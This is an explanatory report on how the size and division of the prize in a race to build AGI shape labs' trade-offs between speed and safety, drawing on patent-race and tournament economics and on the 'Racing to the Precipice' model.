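# How the size and division of the prize shape the race to AGI

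## What the prize is and how it can be divided

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and the governments of the United States and China have a stake in the outcome. Each lab (any team in the race, whether a company or a state project) expects a reward for being first, which economists call a prize. The prize is everything the lab would gain: profit, market position, power or influence over the future. The size of the prize and how it is divided affect how much labs spend on speed and how much on safety.

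Profit is the easiest part of the prize to quantify. In September 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public, Karpf (2026) remarked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the revenue available to all sellers combined, so the figure doesn't show how much the first lab to reach AGI would collect. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to choose a large number.

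Power is harder to value in money. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described an extreme case to employees in October 2026, in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. That firm's AI learns to improve itself, and the firm uses the resulting economic power to shut out its rivals. States hope for a different kind of power, a say over the terms on which everyone uses the technology. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, a policy paper of May 2026, calls for democracies to lead so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

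Lab leaders have been fairly open about the risk of falling behind. In a September 2025 interview, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, granted that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but added, "I actually think the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*, 2025). His example was a company that builds on the assumption that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is five years away when it turns out to be possible in three. Altman called the GPU-melting outcome terrible, but he also reportedly told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applied the point to states, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian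 states to build AI first".

These are statements of belief by interested parties, and Altman's reached the public through unnamed sources. They also describe different losses. Zuckerberg worried about being late, which would hurt Meta even if no single rival took everything, while in Altman's scenario the losers get nothing.

### Four features of a prize

People who describe a "winner-take-all race" often conflate four things that can vary separately: the size of the prize, the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs, the rule for ties, and the value of a small lead. An example with two labs, A and B, and a prize worth 100 is enough to show the differences.

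The size of the prize matters relative to what a lab must spend. Suppose an extra data centre costs 15 and raises lab A's chance of winning everything from 50 to 60 per cent. If the prize is 100, the data centre adds 10 to A's expected winnings, which is less than it costs. If the prize is 200, it adds 20, so A builds it.

The prize gap is the winner's payoff minus the loser's, as a fraction of the winner's. If A gets 100 and B gets nothing, the gap is 1 and the contest is winner-take-all. A division of 75 and 25 gives a gap of two thirds, and equal shares give a gap of zero. The gap can narrow because someone transfers part of the winner's payoff to the loser, or because the loser does tolerably well on its own, for example when customers want a second supplier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the second case with two rival countries, where a safe win pays 1 and a safe loss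 pays 1 minus the winner's advantage. With an advantage of 0.75, A still gets 100 and B gets 25, for a total of 125.

The tie rule determines what each lab gets if they finish together. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play a simulated AI race, the company with the most progress gets a prize of 100, but if the two are level, each gets 50. The prize gap is 1 even though a tie splits the prize. One more step would be worth 50 to a company that is tied at the end. If a tie instead led to a price war that left each company with 20, the same step would be worth 80. The margin that counts as a tie also matters, because if any finish within three months is a tie, a one-week lead gains nothing.

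Contest sensitivity is how much a given lead in time raises a lab's odds of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) sets lab A's odds against lab B at *e* raised to the power *κt*, where *t* is A's lead in months and *κ* (kappa) is the sensitivity. At zero sensitivity the prize is a lottery, and A can expect 50 however early it arrives. At very high sensitivity a day's lead wins the whole 100. At Gan's baseline sensitivity of 0.075, with two labs, a one-month lead raises A's expected prize from 50 to 52, and a one-year lead raises it to 71. Doubling the sensitivity would raise the one-year figure to 86. Gan chose the baseline value, rather than measuring it, so that the labs in his model race at a speed he had assumed.

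Gan mentions whether customers can switch to a model that arrives later as a factor in how sensitive a contest is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a similar curve but divides the lead by a measure of technological uncertainty, so a small lead matters most when the path to the finish is predictable.

The value of the prize and the value of a lead are hard to tell apart in practice because they can have the same effect. In Gan's model, an observer can infer from the labs' speed only the product of contest sensitivity (how much a lead affects who wins) and the prize's share of the industry's total value. A large prize that a lead barely influences can therefore produce exactly the same race as a smaller prize that a lead of a few months would decide.

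### Why speed and safety compete

A prize for speed threatens safety because speed and safety draw on the same stock of chips, staff and time. A lab can use its chips to serve customers, to train stronger models, or to study how to keep models from doing harm, but each chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. In Gan's full-speed scenario, half of a lab's computing power goes to stronger models and 5 per cent to safety, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. Likewise, an engineer who spends March speeding up the next training run cannot spend it looking for faults in the last model.

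A race reduces the time available for safety work more directly than it reduces any other resource. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) assumes that each firm has a top speed at which it could develop the technology without precautions, and that each higher standard of safety slows it down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point about the world as a whole. If all parties place enormous value on arriving first, there is less time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and fewer people and resources go into it. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), thinks that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

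Chips added to safety need not come one for one out of capability research, because a lab can take them from serving customers instead. Cutting research also delays a lab less than proportionally. In Gan's scenario, installed computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips than a faster one had, and halving the share of chips used for research lengthens the final stretch of development from 18 months to about 22. Amodei argues that a reputation for safety attracts recruits and pressures rivals to match it, which he calls a race to the top, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A richer lab may do more of both safety work and capability research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on the danger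 depends on how many firms are competing.

### Hazard, externality and equilibrium

A catastrophe here means a disaster caused by unsafe AI that destroys the value of the prize. Modelers usually describe its risk by its hazard, the rate at which it occurs given that it has not occurred yet. A hazard of 1 per cent a month gives a yearly probability of about 11 per cent, not 12, because each month's 1 per cent applies only to cases where no catastrophe has occurred yet.

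Slowing down does not automatically lower the total danger. Gan separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which accumulates over time, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. A pause stops the training danger, but the danger from the model already in use keeps accumulating. Delay lowers the total if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime.

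An externality is a harm that someone's decision causes to others and that the decision-maker therefore ignores, as a factory may ignore its smoke. The hazard externality is the part of the danger a lab creates that falls on others. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* has no hazard externality, because only a winner (or a tied winner) can lose its earnings to its own risk-taking. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, so each lab's risk-taking endangers the others.

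A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The players may all dislike the outcome. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. This is roughly the pressure that players in a bad equilibrium would experience.

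### What a corner is worth

Suppose labs A and B are equally able, and each can either be careful or cut a corner on safety. If both do the same, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts the corner, its chance rises to 70 per cent. This is a large advantage, about what an eleven-month lead would give at Gan's baseline sensitivity. Each lab that cuts the corner adds 10 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. These numbers are invented. The table gives A's average payoff when winner and loser divide the prize 100/0, 75/25 or 50/50.

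| | B is careful | B cuts the corner |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50 under every division | 27 at 100/0; 36 at 75/25; 45 at 50/50 |
| **A cuts the corner** | 63 at 100/0; 54 at 75/25; 45 at 50/50 | 40 under every division |

In the lower left entry, A has a 70 per cent chance of 75 and a 30 per cent chance of 25, which averages 60. Multiplying this by the 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe destroys it gives 54. The other entries are calculated the same way.

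Whatever B does, cutting the corner raises A's payoff by 13 at 100/0 and by 4 at 75/25, but lowers it by 5 at 50/50. The same is true for B. Under either unequal division, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both labs to cut the corner and get 40 each, although both would have got 50 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a matrix with the same structure to show how advocates of racing see the situation, then disputes that view. It also warns against reading much into the particular numbers beyond their order, and the same caution applies to the numbers here. Cutting the corner stops being worthwhile once the division is more equal than roughly 64/36, but that threshold depends on the assumed odds and danger.

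If cutting the corner raised A's chance only to 55 per cent, as it might in a less sensitive contest, A would lose half a point by cutting it even at 100/0. Doubling the prize to 200 would double every entry and change neither lab's decision, because the prize is the only thing at stake in the example. The size of the prize did affect the data centre decision, because the data centre had a price that did not depend on the prize.

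The table also shows an externality. When A alone cuts the corner at 100/0, A gains 18 from better odds and loses 5 to the added danger. B loses the same 18, plus another 5 to a danger it did nothing to create. An equal division reduces the 18 to zero but leaves B's loss of 5 unchanged. If cutting the corner also saved A 7 in costs, A would do it even at 50/50, and the two labs together would lose 10 to save 7. The table leaves out people outside both labs, who would also suffer from a catastrophe.

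### Five positions

Writers draw five different conclusions about the prize. The first, from the economics of patents and research, is that a large reward for the winner prompts valuable work that would otherwise not be done. The second is a contrary view, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled in 2016, that the winner's advantage itself leads labs to skimp on safety. The third, argued in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and elsewhere, is that rivals will hold back out of self-interest under the right conditions, above all when each can see the other doing so. Fourth, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are among those who would reduce the number of racers, because they expect more firms to mean more effort on speed and less on safety. Finally, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes sharing the prize through windfall clauses, under which a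 winner commits in advance to give up part of an exceptionally large gain.

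## The case for a large first prize in ordinary research and development

Economists had been modeling races for a prize for more than thirty years before Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the idea to AI. The economists usually studied patentable inventions, such as drugs or industrial processes, where a failed project loses the firm's money but does no other harm. In that setting, there are good reasons to give a large reward to whoever comes first.

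The main reason for a large first prize is that inventors collect only part of what their inventions are worth. Customers usually gain more from a new product than they pay for it, and other firms learn from it for free. In 1977 Mansfield and colleagues estimated from case studies of 17 industrial innovations that the median return was 56 per cent for society and 25 per cent for private investors (cited in Doraszelski, 2008, *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*). A firm that looks only at its own return will turn down many projects that would be well worth the money to society as a whole. A patent raises the inventor's share by shutting out copiers for some years.

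Imitation is a related problem. If copying is quick and cheap, coming second pays almost as well as coming first, and each firm would rather let another pay for the research. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, modeled this and found that every firm works faster as the innovator's payoff rises and more slowly as the imitators' payoff rises, so research in the model goes fastest when imitators get nothing. Firms still do some research when the two payoffs are equal, because a firm that waits may find that nobody else succeeds.

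Races can also help when nobody knows which approach will work. IPdigIT's *Patent races pros and cons 2* (2014) quotes the economist Suzanne Scotchmer, who argued that races raise the chance of success when inventors have different ideas about how to solve a problem. When the inventors all have the same idea, the extra attempts are mostly duplication.

### How a race can buy too much research

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms each pay for research at the outset, and the first to finish gets the whole prize. The more a firm pays, the higher its success rate, which is the hazard of finishing. If one firm's rate is 0.2 a year and its rivals' rates add up to 0.3, that firm wins 40 per cent of the time. Its expected prize, discounted to today, is

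*hV* / (*h* + *a* + *r*)

where *V* is the prize, *h* the firm's own success rate, *a* the combined rate of its rivals and *r* the discount rate.

When a firm speeds up, it raises *a* for its rivals and lowers their expected returns. The firm ignores this loss, even though part of its gain is prize money that a rival would otherwise have won. Loury concluded that each firm invests more than is best for society, even when the prize equals the full social value of the invention.

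Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption in Loury's model by having firms pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins. Each firm then spends more when it faces more rivals, rather than less as in Loury's model, because a faster field also shortens the time it expects to pay. Both models produce too much research. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can make firms work faster and take fewer risks than is socially optimal.

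Doraszelski showed that this conclusion depends on the loser getting nothing. The right amount for two competing firms to spend is what they would choose if they pooled their costs and winnings. They spend that amount when losing pays exactly as much as being in the race is worth to a firm while the outcome is still open. If losing pays less, a rival's progress hurts the firm, and both spend too much trying to win. If losing pays more, a rival's progress helps the firm, and both spend too little because each hopes the other will do the work.

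### A worked example with two firms

The following example uses Doraszelski's model with numbers chosen for this report. Two firms each choose a success rate *x* per year and pay *x*²/2 a year until one succeeds, so doubling the success rate quadruples the yearly cost. The discount rate *r* is 0.1. The winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*, which always add up to 1, so only the division of the prize varies.

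Let *V* now stand for the value to a firm of being in the race, and *y* for its rival's success rate. The yearly return on *V* has to equal the expected gain from winning, plus the expected gain or loss from the rival's winning, minus the running cost:

*rV* = *x*(*W* − *V*) + *y*(*L* − *V*) − *x*²/2

The firm does best by setting *x* = *W* − *V*, the point at which a little more speed costs as much as it brings in. The firms are identical, so in the symmetric equilibrium *y* = *x*. Substituting *V* = *W* − *x* gives

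*Wr* + *x*(*W* − *L* − *r*) − 1.5*x*² = 0

When the winner takes all, this becomes 0.1 + 0.9*x* − 1.5*x*² = 0, and *x* is about 0.70. With equal shares it is about 0.15. If the firms acted as one they would choose the *x* that solves *x*² + 0.1*x* − 0.1 = 0, which is about 0.27. To get there without a merger, the loser's prize must equal the value of staying in the race, so *L* = *W* − 0.27. Since the two prizes add up to 1, *W* is about 0.635 and *L* about 0.365, or roughly 64/36. The difference of 0.27 is about 43 per cent of the winner's payoff, which makes the prize gap 0.43. (The corner-cutting example in the previous section also had a threshold near 64/36, but that is a coincidence.)

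| Division (winner/loser) | Success rate of each firm | Average wait for the invention | Value to the two firms together | Value to society if the invention is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.70 | 9 months | 0.61 | 1.54 |
| 76/24 | 0.40 | 15 months | 0.71 | 1.60 |
| 64/36 | 0.27 | 22 months | 0.73 | 1.57 |
| 50/50 | 0.15 | 39 months | 0.70 | 1.45 |

The last two columns are net of research costs and discounted to the start of the race. Winner-take-all is the worst of the four divisions for the firms. They get the invention in nine months but spend so much on research that they would do better to share the prize equally and wait more than three years.

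The last column shows the results if the invention is worth twice as much to society as the firms can collect. Winner-take-all then does better than equal shares, and the best division is about 76/24. If the invention were worth about 5.5 times the prize, winner-take-all would produce exactly the right speed. The economic case for a large first prize therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to people outside the race. Mansfield's estimates suggest that this share is often large, though a rate of return does not translate directly into a multiple of the prize. Doraszelski also mentions contrary evidence that some firms build "fences" of patents around an invention to keep out substitutes and improvements. Such patents may be worth less to society than to the firm.

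A small winner-take-all prize can slow the race as much as a narrower gap between the prizes. With a winner-take-all prize of 0.37, the success rate would also be 0.27, but each firm's place in the race would be worth about 0.10 instead of 0.36. In one of Doraszelski's examples, a first prize of 0.11 with nothing for the loser produces the same effort as prizes of 0.23 and 0.19, but the second pair leaves the firms more than five times better off. Anyone who controls both prizes can therefore choose the speed of the race and the firms' profits separately.

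These models leave out the advantage of being ahead, because a firm's chance of success at any moment depends only on what it is spending then, not on its earlier work. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. When past research counts, a follower that cannot leapfrog the leader drops out, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's. A large first prize may then lead to a short burst of competition followed by a monopoly. Real patent races also seem to discourage the losers, who are almost three times as likely as winners to abandon the invention, according to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020).

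### Prizes for rank

A company runs a similar contest when several vice-presidents compete to become its president. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why a person's salary might triple on the day of a promotion when their skills plainly haven't tripled. They answered that the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone still hoping to win it.

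In their basic model two workers each produce an output that is the sum of effort and luck. The one with the higher output gets *W*₁ and the other gets *W*₂, however narrow the margin. Each worker adds effort until

marginal cost of effort = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0)

The term *g*(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to come out nearly equal, so that a little extra effort decides the result. It corresponds to contest sensitivity. If the result depends mostly on luck, *g*(0) is small and the employer needs a larger difference between the prizes to get the same effort.

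In this formula, effort depends only on the difference between the prizes, so raising both by the same amount affects only whether people enter. In the patent race, raising both prizes does increase effort slightly, because working faster ends the race sooner and brings both payments forward. Adding 0.5 to both prizes in the winner-take-all case above would raise each firm's success rate from 0.70 to 0.74.

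Lazear and Rosen found that a tournament with the right prizes is as efficient as paying each worker for output, provided the workers are indifferent to risk. Tournaments are also more practical when output is hard to measure, because it is often easier to see who did better than by how much. Rosen (1985) explained in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* that a tournament with several rounds needs an especially large prize in the last one, because finalists have no later rounds to look forward to.

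An employer can still set the prizes too far apart. Workers then put in effort whose burden on them outweighs the value of what it produces, and a competing employer can hire them away by offering more equal prizes. That pressure requires someone who sets the prizes and has to attract contestants. Legislators and courts can adjust the terms of patents, though slowly. The prize for AGI comes mostly from markets and from the balance of power between states, and no employer is competing to attract the labs with more equal prizes.

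### When to divide the prize

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between first and second place in a competition, and proposed a ratio of 3 to 1. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, pointed out that he never said what the prizes were for. They assumed the organizer wants to get as much total effort as possible from a fixed sum of prize money.

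In this model, contestants differ in ability, and each knows only their own. Everyone bears the cost of their effort whether they win or not, and the contestant who makes the greatest effort always wins. A single first prize is best if each further unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less. If each further unit costs more than the last, two or more prizes may be better, depending on how abilities are distributed and how steeply the costs rise.

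A larger first prize makes every contestant try harder, especially the ablest. A second prize encourages contestants of middling ability, who have a better chance of winning it, but the ablest try a little less hard because coming second is no longer so bad. When each increase in effort is much harder than the last, the effort gained from middling contestants can exceed the effort lost from the ablest. Moldovanu and Sela give the example of an exam in which the best student gets an A and everyone else fails, so most students would not bother to study.

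All this applies to three or more contestants. With two, a second prize only rewards losing, so an organizer who wants as much effort as possible will never offer one. This is consistent with the 64/36 example, where the aim was the best amount of research and winner-take-all produced more than that. This difference in aims matters when people cite contest theory in favour of a large first prize, because maximizing effort gives the best outcome only when more effort is always worth its cost.

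For patents, the practical question is whether a firm that later makes the same invention independently should have a right to use it. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, argue that such a right can turn the race into a waiting game and tempt firms to spend money inventing what already exists. In a model that includes both effects, they find winner-take-all preferable in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

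Henry (2010), in *Runner-up Patents*, argues that a later inventor should share the patent if they make the discovery within a set period after the first, so that a near-tie counts as a tie. Sharing may weaken the incentive to do research, but it also gives customers two sellers to choose from, and Henry finds that the benefit of this competition outweighs the weaker incentive under very general conditions. Policymakers can set the length of the period, along with how long a patent lasts and how much it covers.

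The two papers' conclusions are probably closer than they look. A firm that waits under Henry's scheme risks missing the deadline and getting nothing, so a short period should limit the waiting that worries Denicolò and Franzoni. How much sharing is wise also depends on the market. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2019), in *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*, find that when demand grows fast and is volatile, firms try to wait each other out, and the law should keep imitation from becoming too cheap. They also find that when growth and volatility are low, and firms have more reason to imitate than is good for society, the law should make imitation expensive enough to start a race, possibly a winner-take-all one.

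### Equal shares and hidden results

One argument for sharing the prize concerns projects that may be impossible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) models a sponsor who has a fixed prize and values only the first success. Researchers don't know whether the task is feasible, and every failure makes them more pessimistic. The sponsor decides how to divide the prize and when to announce that somebody has succeeded.

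Invented numbers make their two-round example easier to follow. Two researchers compete for a prize of 100, and each attempt costs 9. There is a 50 per cent chance that the task is feasible, and if it is, each attempt succeeds half the time. Suppose both try in the first round and both fail.

In a public winner-take-all contest, each researcher sees that the other has failed, and the chance that the task is feasible drops to 20 per cent. A researcher who succeeds in the second round wins 75 on average, because half the time the other succeeds in the same round and they split the prize. A second attempt is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 75, or 7.5. This is less than it costs, so they won't both carry on.

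Now suppose the sponsor keeps the results secret until the end and divides the prize equally among all who succeed in either round. A researcher who has failed doesn't know how the other did. There is a one in six chance that the other succeeded. The task is then certainly feasible, and a second attempt has an even chance of earning 50, so it is worth 25. If the other also failed, a second attempt is worth 7.5, as before. On average, a second attempt is worth about 10.4, which is more than it costs, so both researchers try again.

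Neither change works alone. If the sponsor hides the results but the first to succeed still takes the whole prize, a second attempt is worth only 6.25, because the prize may already be gone. If the sponsor shares the prize but announces every success, a second attempt after two failures is worth 7.5, as before. Halac and colleagues prove in general that public winner-take-all beats any contest that changes only the division or only the announcements. Hidden equal sharing can do better than public winner-take-all when feasibility is in doubt and the innovation is valuable enough. But the sponsor must be able to keep a success secret, which is hard to imagine when the success is a product its maker wants to sell.

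### Taking chances to win

Contestants can try to win by taking risks as well as by working hard. Lazear and Rosen left this out by assuming that workers cannot control how much luck affects their output. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let contestants choose both their effort and the spread of their possible results. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and put in little effort.

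*Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players*, a 2025 paper that builds on Hvide's model, explains why. When luck plays a bigger part, effort makes less difference to who wins, so both players can work less. In Lazear and Rosen's formula, if luck follows a normal distribution, doubling its standard deviation halves *g*(0), and with it the reward for extra effort. Two equally good players still win half the time each, so working less doesn't hurt their chances, but whoever is paying for the contest gets less effort for the same money.

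Overconfidence can reduce this kind of gambling. A player who expects to be the stronger of the two wants luck to matter less, and if both players expect this, both may take less risk than rational players would. Hvide suggests another remedy, giving the top prize to the most moderate result instead of the highest. That might work for fund managers, but it is hard to see how it would apply to an invention.

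The case for a single prize can hold even when contestants take more risk. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) also let contestants choose their own risk, and find that giving the whole budget to the top performer draws the most effort, whether or not each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. This removes the exception that Moldovanu and Sela found for increasingly hard effort. It is compatible with Hvide's result, since a single prize can do better than any other division of the money even if contestants gamble too much under every division. Dasgupta and Stiglitz thought that research races might involve too little risk. The theory therefore doesn't support a general claim that large prizes make people reckless.

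In all of these models, risk means uncertainty about one's own result. If a gamble fails in Hvide's tournament, the gambler comes second and the opponent wins. Haste in a patent race cannot waste much more than the prize is worth, because a firm that expects to lose money can stay out. But a catastrophe from unsafe AI would destroy the rival's prize as well as the gambler's, and the damage could far exceed anything the labs had hoped to win. A lab that had dropped out of the race to avoid the danger would still be exposed to it.

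## The case that the winner's advantage makes labs cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that can end in this kind of catastrophe, which ruins the losers along with the winner. Researchers who later modeled AI races often started from this model or argued against it.

The model has *n* labs. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each lab then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, and its score is *c* − *s*. The lab with the highest score builds the first AI. This AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a catastrophe, regardless of the other labs' safety levels.

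µ determines how much a lab can gain by skipping precautions. When µ is 1, the least able lab can draw level with the most able if it takes no precautions and the most able lab takes all of them. When µ is 10, skipping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the range in ability. The value of µ depends mostly on the technology, though Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

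In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is enmity, and everyone gets 0 in a catastrophe. A lab doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe if *e* = 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could come fairly close to *e* = 1, accepting a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

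### How much safety a lab gives up

In the simplest case, no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth. AI researchers knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Since all the labs know equally little, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* labs wins with probability 1/*n*.

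Suppose one lab lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the lab gains *εes*/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

*s* = µ / (*en*)

or 1, if that is smaller. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *s*.

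With two labs, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. Each lab can expect a quarter of the prize, but each could expect half if both took full precautions. Cutting *e* to 0.5 raises safety to 1 and eliminates the risk. With five labs, the same cut only lowers the risk from 80 to 60 per cent, because a lab that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own carelessness.

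If each lab knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Able labs are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones gamble. The risk is

1 − *n*µ / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

as long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)µⁿ) from there on. With two labs, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each lab's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67 per cent.

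When all capabilities are public, the result depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second lab. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second lab can overtake it by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and can then expect a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. By letting the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *s* is down to Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is higher. A leader with a margin of 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3 at *e* = 1 and 0.6 at *e* = 0.5. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk is

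1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1))

when µ is below *e*. When µ is higher, the risk is this expression plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ).

The table gives the risk of catastrophe for µ = 1.

| Labs and enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two labs, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five labs, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
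| Five labs, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but reduces it much less when labs know something about their capabilities. The exact percentages mean little because nobody has measured µ for AI.

### Why the size of the prize cancels out

"Enmity" (*e*) measures only the prize gap, and hostility is one reason that gap can be wide. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They add that the gap can also be wide because the technology is powerful. A new fighter jet would justify little corner-cutting even against a bitter enemy.

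To separate the gap from the size of the prize, let the winner get *w* and each loser *l*, with a catastrophe still worth 0. In the case without information, lowering safety by *ε* now gains a lab *εs*(*w* − *l*)/µ and costs it *εw*/*n*. Setting these equal gives

*s* = µ*w* / (*n*(*w* − *l*))

again up to a maximum of 1. If *w* and *l* both double, *s* stays the same. With two labs and µ = 1, a winner-take-all race therefore carries a 50 per cent risk whether the prize is a billion dollars or a trillion. Dividing the prize 75/25 cuts the risk to 25 per cent, and dividing it 67/33 removes it.

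A larger prize did speed up the patent races in the previous section, because firms paid for their research with money. In this model, the only downside of speed for a lab is a higher chance of losing the prize to a catastrophe. The expected loss from going faster therefore grows in proportion to the prize, as does the expected gain, so the size of the prize cancels out. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* relies on the same cancellation when it adds profit-sharing to the model.

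The size of the prize also makes no difference in a quite different model. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends all profits. A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits with the danger of that progress, and doubling all profits leaves that percentage unchanged.

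The size of the prize matters again when a lab has something else to lose. Suppose each of two labs has an existing business worth 100 that would survive a rival's win but not a catastrophe. With a winner-take-all prize of 100, the winner ends up with 200 and the loser with 100. The effective gap is a half, and at µ = 1 both labs take full precautions. If the prize is 200, the payoffs are 300 and 100, and the risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent. At 1,000 the risk is 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent for labs with nothing else to lose. A very large prize is dangerous in this example because the lab's existing business is worth little by comparison.

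Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a related result, that raising the average harm from a catastrophe never reduces the expected safety of the race and may increase it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues instead that a loss shared by all the racers does not affect a lab's decision whether to move first, because the lab would suffer the loss either way. The disagreement depends on whether a lab believes that its own care changes the odds of a catastrophe. A lab that expects its rival to be just as reckless has less reason to hold back, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

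If safety costs labs money as well as slowing them down, a larger prize can make them more careful. For example, if full safety costs each of the two labs 10 and partial safety costs proportionally less, then with µ = 1 and no existing business, a winner-take-all prize of 100 gives a safety level of 0.4. A prize of 200 gives 0.45, because the cost of safety is smaller relative to the prize. Whether a larger prize makes labs more or less careful therefore depends on what else they could lose and how much they pay for safety.

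### Whether information makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows as labs learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas only partly support this. The risk is never higher when labs know no one's capabilities, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. But going from knowing only their own to knowing everyone's can lower or raise the risk. With two labs, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent when µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, and raises it from 8 to 23 per cent when µ = 4 and *e* = 1.

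When labs know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner must be a weak lab, and a weak lab wins only if all the others are weak too. With two labs, doubling µ when it is already large makes a reckless winner about a quarter as likely. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race between the top two labs, and doubling µ only cuts the chance of a close race by about half. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended sharing more information where µ and enmity are low, and more secrecy where either is high.

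Emery-Xu and colleagues objected that the lab with the highest score always wins in this model, when research also involves luck. In their version two states compete, and state 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and the e in this formula is the mathematical constant. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. It is a form of contest sensitivity, and the curve is the one Gan uses for leads in time. At *m* = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning. At *m* = 6 the chance is 65 per cent, and as *m* grows without limit the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

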